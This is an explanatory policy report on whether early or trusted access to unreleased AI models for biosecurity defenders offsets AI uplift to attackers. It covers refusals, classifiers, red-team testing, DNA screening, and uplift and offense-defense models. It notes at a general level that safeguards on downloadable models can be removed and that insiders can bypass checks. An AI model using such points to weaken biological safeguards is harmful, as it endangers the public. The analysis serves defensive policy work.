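# Early access to advanced AI for biosecurity defenders, and whether it offsets the help AI gives attackers

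## How biosecurity teams use unreleased AI models, and what "offset" means

Biosecurity is the effort to stop people from making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents, whether maliciously or without authorisation. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, have complicated that work by becoming good at biology. The companies that build them have responded in part by letting some outside specialists examine models before release and giving some vetted outside scientists a version that ordinary customers cannot use. Many of the examiners work as a red team, which means they look for weaknesses as an attacker would, so that somebody can repair them.

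Early access is meant to help defenders see dangers coming and prepare for them. But the same models may also help attackers, who may need to succeed only once, and biological defences such as vaccines can take a long time to build.

### One ability, two uses

To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it will protect against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses this example to explain why the company finds good and bad requests so hard to tell apart. A model that can explain why a laboratory experiment failed is useful to a vaccine developer and to an attacker for the same reason, and the question may not show which of them is asking. People in the field call such abilities dual-use. Developers could try to remove them altogether, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that broad suppression could also hold back medicine, public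 health and defensive research.

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with what they could do without it. Someone without AI still has the internet, textbooks and perhaps a degree, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the analogy of a ladder: every actor starts with some rungs in place, AI adds a few more, and the rungs still missing keep the actor from causing harm.

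No model therefore has a single uplift figure. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the information. States gain proportionally less because they are already highly capable, though even a small gain could matter more when a state makes it.

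### What stands between a model and an attack

The first barrier is that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a middle course for dual-use questions from the general public, in which the model answers in general terms but leaves out the detail a novice would need.

Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. On Claude Fable 5, a blocked request goes to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it cut these blocks by about 85% in its own testing, mostly by allowing everyday health and teaching questions. Professional virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. A developer can switch off a classifier for a chosen customer,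 whereas a trained refusal is part of the model itself. Neither safeguard is dependable in a model whose files anyone can download, because users can remove it.

DNA synthesis screening comes at a later stage. Laboratories can order DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare them with databases of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), comparing orders with databases is increasingly insufficient as AI design tools improve.

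Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that limit the damage once a pathogen is spreading. More broadly, a countermeasure is anything that prevents, detects or limits biological harm, including screening and better air filtration. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes AI models that search genomic data for signs of a new pathogen and guide the design of treatments. People must still test, manufacture and deliver a promising design before it can protect anyone.

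### Three practices that often go under one name

Pre-release testing produces better safeguards. Specialist organisations and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do the testing, and they may have the model for only a few weeks. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra eighteen days before it delivered its final report, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Testers give the developer the model's scores on dangerous tasks and an account of where the safeguards failed, and the developer decides what to fix. This testing is largely voluntary in the United States. SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the tests, and that no rule requires them to act on the findings.

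Defender early access gives people who maintain defences outside the AI company an unreleased model weeks or months before its general release, so that they can build or repair something of their own. The best-known case is Project Glasswing, a software scheme in which Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies its Claude Mythos model to find flaws in their own systems, about two months before the related Fable model reached the public. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* reports that the launch partners included 12 large technology firms. Such a scheme mainly benefits the people who rely on the repaired systems, and the developer may get little back beyond reports of what worked. In biology, the equivalent product would be a better screening program, a new diagnostic test or a vaccine candidate.

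Trusted access lets vetted users keep a model, or abilities of a model, that stays closed to everyone else, with no release date at which the arrangement ends. For example, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is for vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, at first only in US organisations. Institutions have to qualify for OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which considers their governance, biosafety and security controls. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of risk for specialised biological tools.

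In return for access, trusted users mostly agree to monitoring and to limits on what they use the model for. The developer can narrow or withdraw their access. Some programmes also expect users to build something. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites developers who intend to build defensive tools.

The same model can be used in all three practices, which is one reason people confuse them. A company may commission thorough tests without doing anything to help outside defenders, or run a generous access programme while its public product has weak safeguards.

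### The case for early access, and the objection

The case for early access depends on four steps. Defenders have to see a new AI ability before attackers have it, foresee a particular misuse of it, build a defence, and deploy that defence before attackers catch up. The head start is the time in which defenders have the ability and attackers do not. Defenders have to finish the last three steps within it, or at least before attackers who have gained the ability can turn it into an attack.

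Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls a closely related window the "adaptation buffer", the period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. She says it can be lengthened by delaying the spread of the ability or by forecasting it sooner. Many of the preparations she lists, such as stockpiling protective equipment, don't require AI. For those defences, a credible warning would be as useful as access to the model, which weakens the case for access programmes.

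The case for early access is stronger for defences that do need the model. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to build the best defensive applications with trusted partners before less responsible actors can misuse similar abilities. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) modelled a contest over software flaws and found that defenders gain from being ahead of attackers. Giving both sides a better model at the same time did not help defenders and could leave them worse off. Withholding a model from defenders is also risky, since attackers may obtain similar tools elsewhere, as *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out for cybersecurity.

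All four links have to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 40% of the time. Access secures only the first link. The analysts who coined the term "differential access" for schemes that favour defenders reported in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity at the organisations that need it most. They were writing about software, where this should be easier than in biosecurity because the defender's product is code.

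The objection is that biology favours the attacker at nearly every step. An attacker chooses one route and may need to succeed only once, while defenders have to cover the routes they can think of and remain exposed to the ones they can't. Defence also takes longer. Even in software, a patch has to be tested and then installed on every machine, and a vaccine needs laboratories, factories and clinics. SecureBio describes biological risks as self-replicating and "offense-dominant", and says they are harder to observe and measure than cyber risks. Dangerous ability in biology is likely to grow gradually, with no clear threshold, which makes misuse harder to foresee. A vetted user could also turn out to be an attacker, and the safeguards on the public model would not apply to them.

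Physical work delays attackers as well as defenders. Attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill, and Chan and colleagues conclude that laboratory work remains a substantial barrier for them. Much of the dispute is about which side's delay is longer, and whether AI shortens one more than the other.

### What would count as an offset

An offset exists when defensive gains are large enough that the expected harm from biological attacks is no higher than it would have been without the AI. Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. In a simplified form,

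H = N × p × D

where N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the average damage from a success. The condition for an offset is that H with the AI, including every defence built with its help, is less than or equal to H without it.

In a hypothetical example, AI doubles the number of attempted attacks and raises the chance that each succeeds by half, so expected harm triples. Defenders with early access then produce diagnostic tests and air filters that reduce the damage from each successful attack by 40%. Expected harm falls to 1.8 times its original level. Early access has averted a great deal of harm, but a full offset would require the damage per attack to fall by two thirds. A programme can therefore be well worth running without offsetting the harm added by AI.

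A few years without an attack would not show that early access offsets the help AI gives attackers, because most of the expected harm may come from rare, very large attacks. OpenAI's plan covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, which makes sense for public health, but lives saved in a natural outbreak count towards an offset only if the same defence would also reduce the harm from an attack.

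Whether defensive gains offset the help AI gives attackers depends largely on what "without the AI" means. When assessing a single model, the comparison is with a world that still has every other model. If an equally able one is already free to download, the new model gives attackers little additional uplift, and a modest defensive gain could cancel it. Assessing the spread of AI as a whole means comparing with a world in which AI of this kind had not spread at all, so the help to attackers includes what they get from models whose developers take few precautions.

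The trend is much harder to offset. Toner observes that the cost of reproducing a given level of ability falls so quickly that a task needing a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. According to an earlier analysis in Lawfare, little specific danger followed when the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 with a freely downloadable model, because the skills were general. The same pattern would be more dangerous with weapons-relevant skills. Specialised biological tools already spread this way, and in a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

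A company can therefore offset the uplift from its own model while barely offsetting the uplift from the wider trend in AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that modify an AI's capabilities from adaptation by the society around it. Offsetting the trend depends on adaptation, because a tighter classifier protects only one product, while cleaner indoor air also works against an attacker who used another company's model or no model.

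### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers cannot directly measure expected harm with and without AI from public evidence. They can use theoretical arguments to work out whether attackers or defenders have the advantage under stated conditions, but not whether those conditions hold. With a formal model, they can also calculate the size of the effect, given the model's assumptions. The assumptions in Landolt and colleagues' model are about software.

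Controlled trials measure uplift most directly, by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that legal limits and the danger of publishing harmful information often force researchers to substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The findings also become outdated quickly as models improve, and a trial on an attacker's tasks doesn't measure what defenders gain. Pre-release tests are more up to date, but they show what a model can do and what it refuses on fixed tasks, not whether a person could finish the work in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory studies.

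Case reports of weaknesses that defenders found and repaired can prove that every step in the chain has worked at least once. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because failures attract fewer reports. The record of an access programme shows who received access and what they built, but the results may be only promising demonstrations, and OpenAI itself asks for measurements that distinguish these from validated progress. Forecasters and expert panels can weigh all of this evidence to estimate overall risk, but their estimate is a judgement, often made without data on how states use AI, much of which is classified.

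## Does an attacker need to succeed only once? The argument from asymmetry

The argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once is also common in computer security, where an intruder needs only one way in. A report on cyber conflict by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, repeated the argument but concluded that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because they could scale up their work and respond to attacks in real time. So attackers can have a built-in advantage and still gain less than defenders from a new tool. In biosecurity, the argument depends on how diseases spread as well as on how many openings an attacker has.

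### Why biology seems to favour attackers

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* by Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster in 2025. They identified five asymmetries between attackers and defenders and concluded that attackers currently have a distinct advantage. According to the summary in Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), four of the five favour attackers:

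- Pathogens multiply after release, while vaccines and drugs have to go through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution.
- Making a dangerous agent costs far less than defending against it, and defenders have to keep paying for stockpiles and response teams indefinitely.
- An attacker can pick one pathogen, one place and one moment. Defenders face more than 1,500 known human pathogens, plus any variants that somebody might engineer.
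- Attackers can fail and try again, whereas a single failure by defenders could lead to a global catastrophe.

Defenders have better access to tools and knowledge than attackers. Governments, research institutes and drug companies have more money and better facilities, and they can work in the open. Turner thinks this advantage is slight and could erode as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI spreads. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal that might preserve it, under which only legitimate scientists would keep access to the biological data most open to misuse. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the restriction would mainly affect open academic work, and it could slow research.

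The engineered variants on RAND's list are still largely hypothetical. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments to confirm the result.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also conclude that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Like the RAND team, they cite self-replication and slow cures, and they add that many viruses still have no cure. (Their remark that an adversary needs only one overlooked vulnerability is about power grids and water systems, where operators may leave software unpatched for years.) They infer that nobody should spread a dual-use technology widely if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. This is an argument against open release, but it is compatible with giving the same technology to vetted defenders.

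Part of the lag is commercial. In *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats*, Adalja, Pannu and Inglesby (2026) point out that companies plan new products around known populations, clear regulation and steady demand. A deliberate attack offers none of these in advance. US government programmes have taken on some of the financial risk, but the uncertainty remains, and a better AI model would not create a market for a vaccine that may never be needed.

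*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. If so, having a better model than attackers helps defenders less in biology than in fields where most of the work of fixing a weakness is finding it.

None of these authors measured the size of the attackers' advantage, and their points concern different parts of the formula for expected harm, H = N × p × D. Self-replication raises D, the damage from a successful attack. Being able to try again after failing raises N, the number of attempts. The long list of pathogens makes it harder for defenders to lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Even if all of this is true, p could still be very small.

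### Why both sides of the argument can be right

An attack takes several steps and fails if any one of them fails, so defenders need to stop only one step. *The Defender's Advantage*, an essay in a personal newsletter on synthetic biology and national security, makes this case and adds that defenders can build for threats they have not identified. A surveillance network or a vaccine platform can be reused against new threats, while each plot has to start from the beginning. The essay puts its confidence at 76 out of 100 that synthetic biology favours defenders in speed and generality, provided that governments regulate and fund it properly, which is a large proviso. It also concedes that attackers benefit from the same advances.

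The two arguments are compatible because the reply concerns the chance that a given attempt succeeds, while the "only once" argument concerns the chance that at least one of many attempts does.

In a hypothetical example, an attack has six steps, and an attacker without AI has a 50% chance of passing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing all six is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. Having to pass every step seems to be a strong obstacle here, since about 98 in 100 attempts fail. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of passing all six rises to 11.8%, about 7.5 times as high. Most attempts still fail, but a moderate improvement at each step has greatly increased the overall chance of success.

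If each of N independent attempts has probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 50 attempts, AI raises this chance from about 55% to over 99%.

The same example shows how much a defence has to do. Let u be the uplift factor, the number by which AI multiplies an attempt's chance of success, and let d be the share of otherwise successful attempts that a new defence stops. Expected harm was N × p × D before AI. With AI and the new defence, it is N × (u × p) × (1 − d) × D. If AI changes neither the number of attempts nor the damage, N, p and D cancel out, and an offset requires

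u × (1 − d) ≤ 1, or d ≥ 1 − 1/u.

Offsetting an uplift factor of 2 requires a defence that stops half of otherwise successful attempts. A factor of 7.5 requires stopping about 87%, and a factor of 20 requires stopping 95%.

| Invented example | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a defence that stops 50% | With AI and a defence that stops 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1.6% | 11.8% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
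| Expected successes in 50 attempts | 0.8 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts | 55% | over 99% | 95% | 54% |

In this example, a defence that stops half of the otherwise successful attempts would prevent about three attacks but barely reduce the chance of at least one success. Preventing three attacks matters a great deal if each would kill a limited number of people. But if a single success would be a global catastrophe, the bottom row matters more, and a defence that stops far fewer than 87% of these attempts achieves little.

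d is a share of the attempts that would have succeeded, which is harder to achieve than the same share of all attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts with AI, about 118 would succeed and 882 would fail anyway. If clumsy attackers were the easiest to catch, a defence could stop 900 attempts but only 18 of the 118 that would have succeeded. Its operators could truthfully report stopping 90% of attempts, even though d was only about 15%.

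Defenders can reach 87% by combining several weaker defences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and then gives the calculation. If layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets through all of them is the product of each layer's chance of missing it. Three layers that each miss half of attacks would let through one in eight, so together they would stop 87.5%, just enough to offset the uplift in the example. These would have to be new layers, because screening and policing that existed before AI are already part of the baseline.

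### Steps and layers that fail together

The multiplication in the example is valid only if the steps are independent, and they probably aren't, because a person who is good at one part of a difficult project tends to be good at others.

Suppose half of attackers are skilled, with an 80% chance of success at each step, and half are unskilled, with a 20% chance. The average chance per step is still 50%, but the skilled group completes all the steps 26% of the time and the unskilled group almost never does. About 13% of all attempts then succeed without AI, eight times as many as in the original example.

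The uplift then depends on whom AI helps. If it raises unskilled attackers from 20% to 60% and does nothing for skilled ones, the average per step rises to 70%, as before. But overall success rises only from 13% to 15%, and a defence that stops about 15% of otherwise successful attempts would offset that. If AI instead lifts skilled attackers to 95% and unskilled ones to 45%, the average is again 70%, but overall success nearly triples and defenders have to stop about 65%. The average improvement across all users is therefore not enough to work out how good the defences must be.

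In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by defining the chance of success at each step as the chance for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances then gives the correct overall chance, even if the steps aren't independent. They still had to assume that the chances don't vary with the type of attacker, and they ignored correlation between stages. They worked through the calculation for cyberattacks, but when they tried it for biology, they found the public evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

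Chan and colleagues found that AI helps mainly with digital work and much less with physical work. If AI raised three of the six steps to 70% and left the other three at 50%, the uplift factor would be 2.7, and the defence would need to stop about 64% of otherwise successful attacks to offset it. Even perfect help with those three steps could not raise the overall chance above 12.5%. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a simple mathematical model of this kind of chain and found that the hardest step is the main limit on an attacker. In their model, highly capable actors are the most likely source of an attack when there are many steps, but weaker and far more numerous actors quickly overtake them as the number of steps falls. An AI system that removed a step entirely could therefore change which actors are most likely to carry out an attack, as well as how often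 attempts succeed.

Defensive layers can also fail together. If two of the three layers in the earlier example always missed the same attacks, the three would stop only 75%. Insiders could realistically cause this, since Chan and colleagues warn that they can bypass identity checks, authorisation and monitoring. A vetted user of a trusted-access programme who turned hostile would be such an insider. Defenders get more protection from layers that have little in common, such as a check on DNA orders and cleaner air in buildings, than from several checks on the same request.

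### How many attempts there are

The jump from 55% to over 99% assumes 50 attempts. With five, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 8% to about 47%, and with one, from 1.6% to 11.8%. Bioterrorism has been very rare, so one or five attempts may be more realistic than 50, at least if only serious attempts are counted.

An estimate based on real evidence gives a similar increase in risk, but from a much lower starting point. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, considered future AI that could coach many more science graduates through difficult laboratory work and help them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that without new precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is a roughly sevenfold increase, close to the invented figure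 of 7.5. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 1.5% to about 10%, which is still far from certain. The ranges around both yearly figures are wide and overlap: 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI, and 0.15% to 13% with it.

AI could also increase the number of attempts by persuading more people that they could succeed. If attempts doubled in the original example, expected harm would rise fifteenfold and the break-even share would go from 87% to 93%.

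Attempts also aren't independent of one another. Attackers who learn from a failure have a better chance next time, which supports RAND's point about tolerance for failure, but those caught by the police can't try again. And if all 50 attackers followed the same faulty plan, perhaps because they had consulted the same AI model, they could all fail together. If the attempts always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be 1.6% instead of 55%, although the expected number of successes would be the same.

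### Attackers who adapt, and defences that limit damage

A defence loses value when attackers can go around it. Suppose a new defence stops 90% of otherwise successful attempts on the route it covers, which is above the break-even share. If one attacker in ten switches to an equally good route that it does not cover, the overall share stopped falls to 81%, and the defence no longer offsets the help AI gives attackers. Even a switch by about 4% of attackers would be enough. Switching would matter less if the other route were harder, but the margin is small, which is a reason to prefer defences that work against many threats. Turner recommends investing in rapid diagnostic tests and in disinfecting air and surfaces for this reason.

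Some attackers may adapt by giving up. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes a US strategy of deterring biological attacks by being able to withstand them. Such a policy would lower N without stopping any attack in progress. It would probably work better on a state with something to lose than on a person who wants to cause harm whatever the consequences.

The break-even rule also leaves out defences that do nothing to prevent an attack but reduce the harm it causes. If r is the share of damage that such measures avert, the condition becomes

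u × (1 − d) × (1 − r) ≤ 1.

With an uplift factor of 7.5, defenders would have to stop 87% of otherwise successful attempts to offset the uplift by prevention alone. They could also offset it by stopping 60% and cutting the damage from the rest by two thirds. Physical protection is one way to limit damage before vaccines are available, and RAND researchers have studied it in three catastrophic pandemic scenarios, including one with a pathogen that spreads rapidly between people.

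For a disease that spreads, modest protection can avert a large share of the damage. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If better air and masks halve transmission, each person infects 1.5 others and the tenth round has about 58 new cases. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, so the true gap would be smaller. Exponential growth multiplies the benefit of any measure that slows transmission from the start, though it is also one of the main reasons for thinking that biology favours attackers.

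### There is no single balance between offence and defence

People often summarise all this by calling biology "offence-dominant". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study for that view. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) objects that the phrase can refer to the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage, or the difficulty of each side's task, and concludes that asking which side is favoured is "probably not so useful". A technology can move these measures in opposite directions. For example, a state that could protect its own population from a pathogen would suffer less in an outbreak but have less reason to fear using the pathogen itself. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance for AI unclear and often contentious.

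Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, prefer to describe a separate offence-defence balance for each objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They also criticise how analysts often define the balance, as a ratio of costs. On that definition, the balance is 3:1 if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million. This assumes that an attacker would need $6 million to defeat a defender who has spent $2 million, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

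Their model of software flaws shows how. Suppose a system has V flaws, the attacker finds a of them at random and the defender finds and repairs b. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

a × (V − b) / V.

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender has not repaired. This number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 at nine each and zero at ten each. Investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, who eventually repairs them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions.

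In this model, early access could also help defenders. If the attacker finds five flaws and a defender with a better tool finds nine, the expected number of usable flaws drops from 2.5 to 0.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which may happen when both use highly optimised tools. By the same logic, a biosecurity red team that tests the model attackers will later use has a better chance of finding the same misuses they would.

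Whether biology follows the same curve is an open question. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but they gave four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers one point of attack reduces the attacker's success there to almost nothing.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps.
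- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any of them.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, then on average five missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 50 get through when 100 face 100. Defenders can't fill the sky with interceptors, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way, so the attacker continues to benefit as both sides add more.

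In biology the answer depends on what counts as a point of attack. If each pathogen counts as one, defenders would need countermeasures for more than 1,500 known pathogens and for variants that nobody has made yet. They can't do that, and for viruses without a cure they can't meet the first condition either. But pathogens spread between people by far fewer routes, and an air filter can remove them without anyone identifying them first. Early access therefore looks more promising for broad protection than for designing one vaccine at a time.

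The scaling argument applies only to growth in abilities that both sides already have. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe caution that entirely new abilities are much harder to assess. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had given defenders a large advantage in ground combat. AI may bring similar changes to biology, favouring either attackers or defenders.

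The argument also requires defenders to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies' computer systems, where an attacker who invests will beat a defender who doesn't, whatever the long-run balance between attack and defence. Investment in cleaner indoor air would have to come largely from the owners of schools, offices and trains, few of whom are likely to take part in an AI company's access programme.

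## What a head start is worth to defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model counts how many flaws each side finds but leaves out when they find them, and a patch that arrives after an attack is too late to stop it. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (July 2026), Landolt and colleagues modelled the contest over software flaws as a race. They used this approach to work out how much early access to a new model an AI company should give defenders.

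### A race between a patch and an attack

The game's three players are an AI company with a new model, a defender who looks after some software, and an attacker who wants to break into it. The company moves first. It decides who gets the model and when, knowing that the other two will play as well as they can. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.

The defender and the attacker then compete over 48 weekly rounds, and each can try one step per round. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users still have to install the patch, which takes about nine weeks to reach everyone, a figure Landolt and colleagues took from industry data. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it), and can then attack every week until everyone has the patch. Shipping the patch also helps the attacker, who may be able to find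 the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

The company chooses a release window, W, the number of rounds in which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the old one. A window of zero is a public release, and any higher number is a pre-release to the defender followed by a public release. The company can also choose an embargo, which keeps both sides on the old model throughout.

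The company's payoff is

U = u − c × ℓ

where u is the defender's welfare, ℓ is the number of rounds for which the company withholds the model from the attacker, and c is what each of those rounds costs the company. Welfare is negative because the defender can only lose. A week of attacks on completely unpatched software costs one point, and less as users install the patch. The defender also pays a small cost for each action. With c at 0.05, a 24-week window costs the company 1.2 points, so it is worthwhile only if it saves the defender more than that. A real company might care less about defenders' losses than this formula implies, and Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that it could choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

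Each step has a probability κ of succeeding in a given round, which depends on the AI model in use. On average, a step takes 1/κ rounds, so one with a 25% chance takes four. The expected time for a whole series of steps is the sum of these waits:

expected time = 1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + 1/κ₃ + …

For Claude Mythos Preview, κ is 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping always takes one round. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the expected times are

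attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 rounds

defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 rounds

The attacker is therefore ready about three weeks before the defender ships the patch. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a 0.22 chance of finding the flaw and a 0.14 chance of writing the exploit in each round, and needs about 12 rounds to do both. In that case, the defender ships the patch about a week and a half before the attacker is ready.

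The same calculation for all five models in the study shows how the race has changed:

| Model used by both sides | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 rounds | 35 rounds |
| o4-mini | 23 rounds | 21 rounds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 rounds | 15 rounds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 rounds | 13 rounds |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 rounds | 10 rounds |

The attacker's lead depends partly on which skills have improved fastest, so a future model could narrow it. Landolt and colleagues attribute the lead to the defender's longer series of steps, but the defender had just as many steps with GPT-4o and would still have shipped a patch first. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the chance of writing an exploit in a given round rose more than sixfold, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose a little more than threefold.

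### What the game predicts

If both sides always have the same model, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's losses barely change, falling from 13.8 points to 13.2. Keeping the attacker one model behind for the whole game lowers the attack frequency to 0.26 and the losses to 9.5 points.

Early access reduces the damage by about 28%. The reduction is limited because early access helps defenders write patches sooner but doesn't make users install them faster. A patch that ships in week 10 doesn't reach everyone until about week 19, and an attacker who is one model behind is ready in week 12.

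A temporary head start works almost as well as a permanent one. When there are two flaws to repair, the company's best head start lasts 24 rounds, or about 168 days. It lowers the attack frequency to 0.27 and saves the defender 3.5 points, compared with about 3.75 for a permanent head start. When there is one flaw, the best head start typically lasts 12 rounds, or 84 days.

These results give some support to the idea that early access can offset the help AI gives attackers. With the 168-day window, attacks are no more frequent than when both sides had GPT-4o, and the defender loses less. But GPT-4o was already a capable model, so the results don't show how attacks and losses would compare with a world without AI.

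### How far to trust the numbers

Landolt and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to estimate the game's success rates rather than measuring them. They gave the model five roles, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and had it estimate each rate from published test results and other evidence. To check whether the conclusion depended on the exact figures, they redrew the rates 150 times for each step from one model to the next, using the disagreement among the roles as the margin of error. A pre-release was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws.

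This doesn't mean that a pre-release has an 80% to 95% chance of being right in the real world. Five roles played by one language model probably share many errors, so their disagreement may understate the uncertainty. The game's rules also favour a pre-release. Under them, a weaker attacker can never make the defender worse off, so the only argument against waiting is the cost to the company. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window was neither zero nor the whole game. A higher cost would shorten the window, so 168 days is better read as an illustration than a recommendation.

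The benefit also depends on how much better the new model is. For the step from GPT-4o to o4-mini, a pre-release prevents 41% of attacks on average. For the smaller step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it prevents 14%, and in at least a tenth of the draws the defender gains nothing.

Another simplification is that the defender can always see how far the attacker has got. This makes the defender stronger than in real life, although Landolt and colleagues argue that it doesn't change which release policy is best. A more serious simplification for biosecurity is that the attacker cannot get an equally good model from another company during the early-access window. Landolt and colleagues left competition between AI companies to future work.

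### From patches to vaccines

In the game, writing and testing patches were the two skills that most affected the defender's results. In biology, testing is usually much slower, and manufacture and delivery come after it. The expected-time formula still applies, but a better AI model raises κ only for the steps it can help with.

Suppose a vaccine takes four weeks to design and 40 weeks to test, manufacture and deliver. If AI halves the design time, the total falls from 44 weeks to 42. Even an instant design would save only four weeks. As the computer work gets faster, work in laboratories, factories and clinics takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Attackers face the same limit because they also have laboratory work to do.

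Software defenders can also copy a finished patch at almost no cost, and once a user installs it, the flaw is gone from that machine. But manufacturers have to produce a vaccine dose by dose, health workers have to give it to one person at a time, and it may protect only some recipients.

Defenders may have an easier job in biology than in software in one respect. A software patch can help an attacker find the flaw it fixes, which is one reason slow installation harms the defender so much in the game. A stock of masks or a ventilation system doesn't give attackers similar help.

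### How long vaccines have taken

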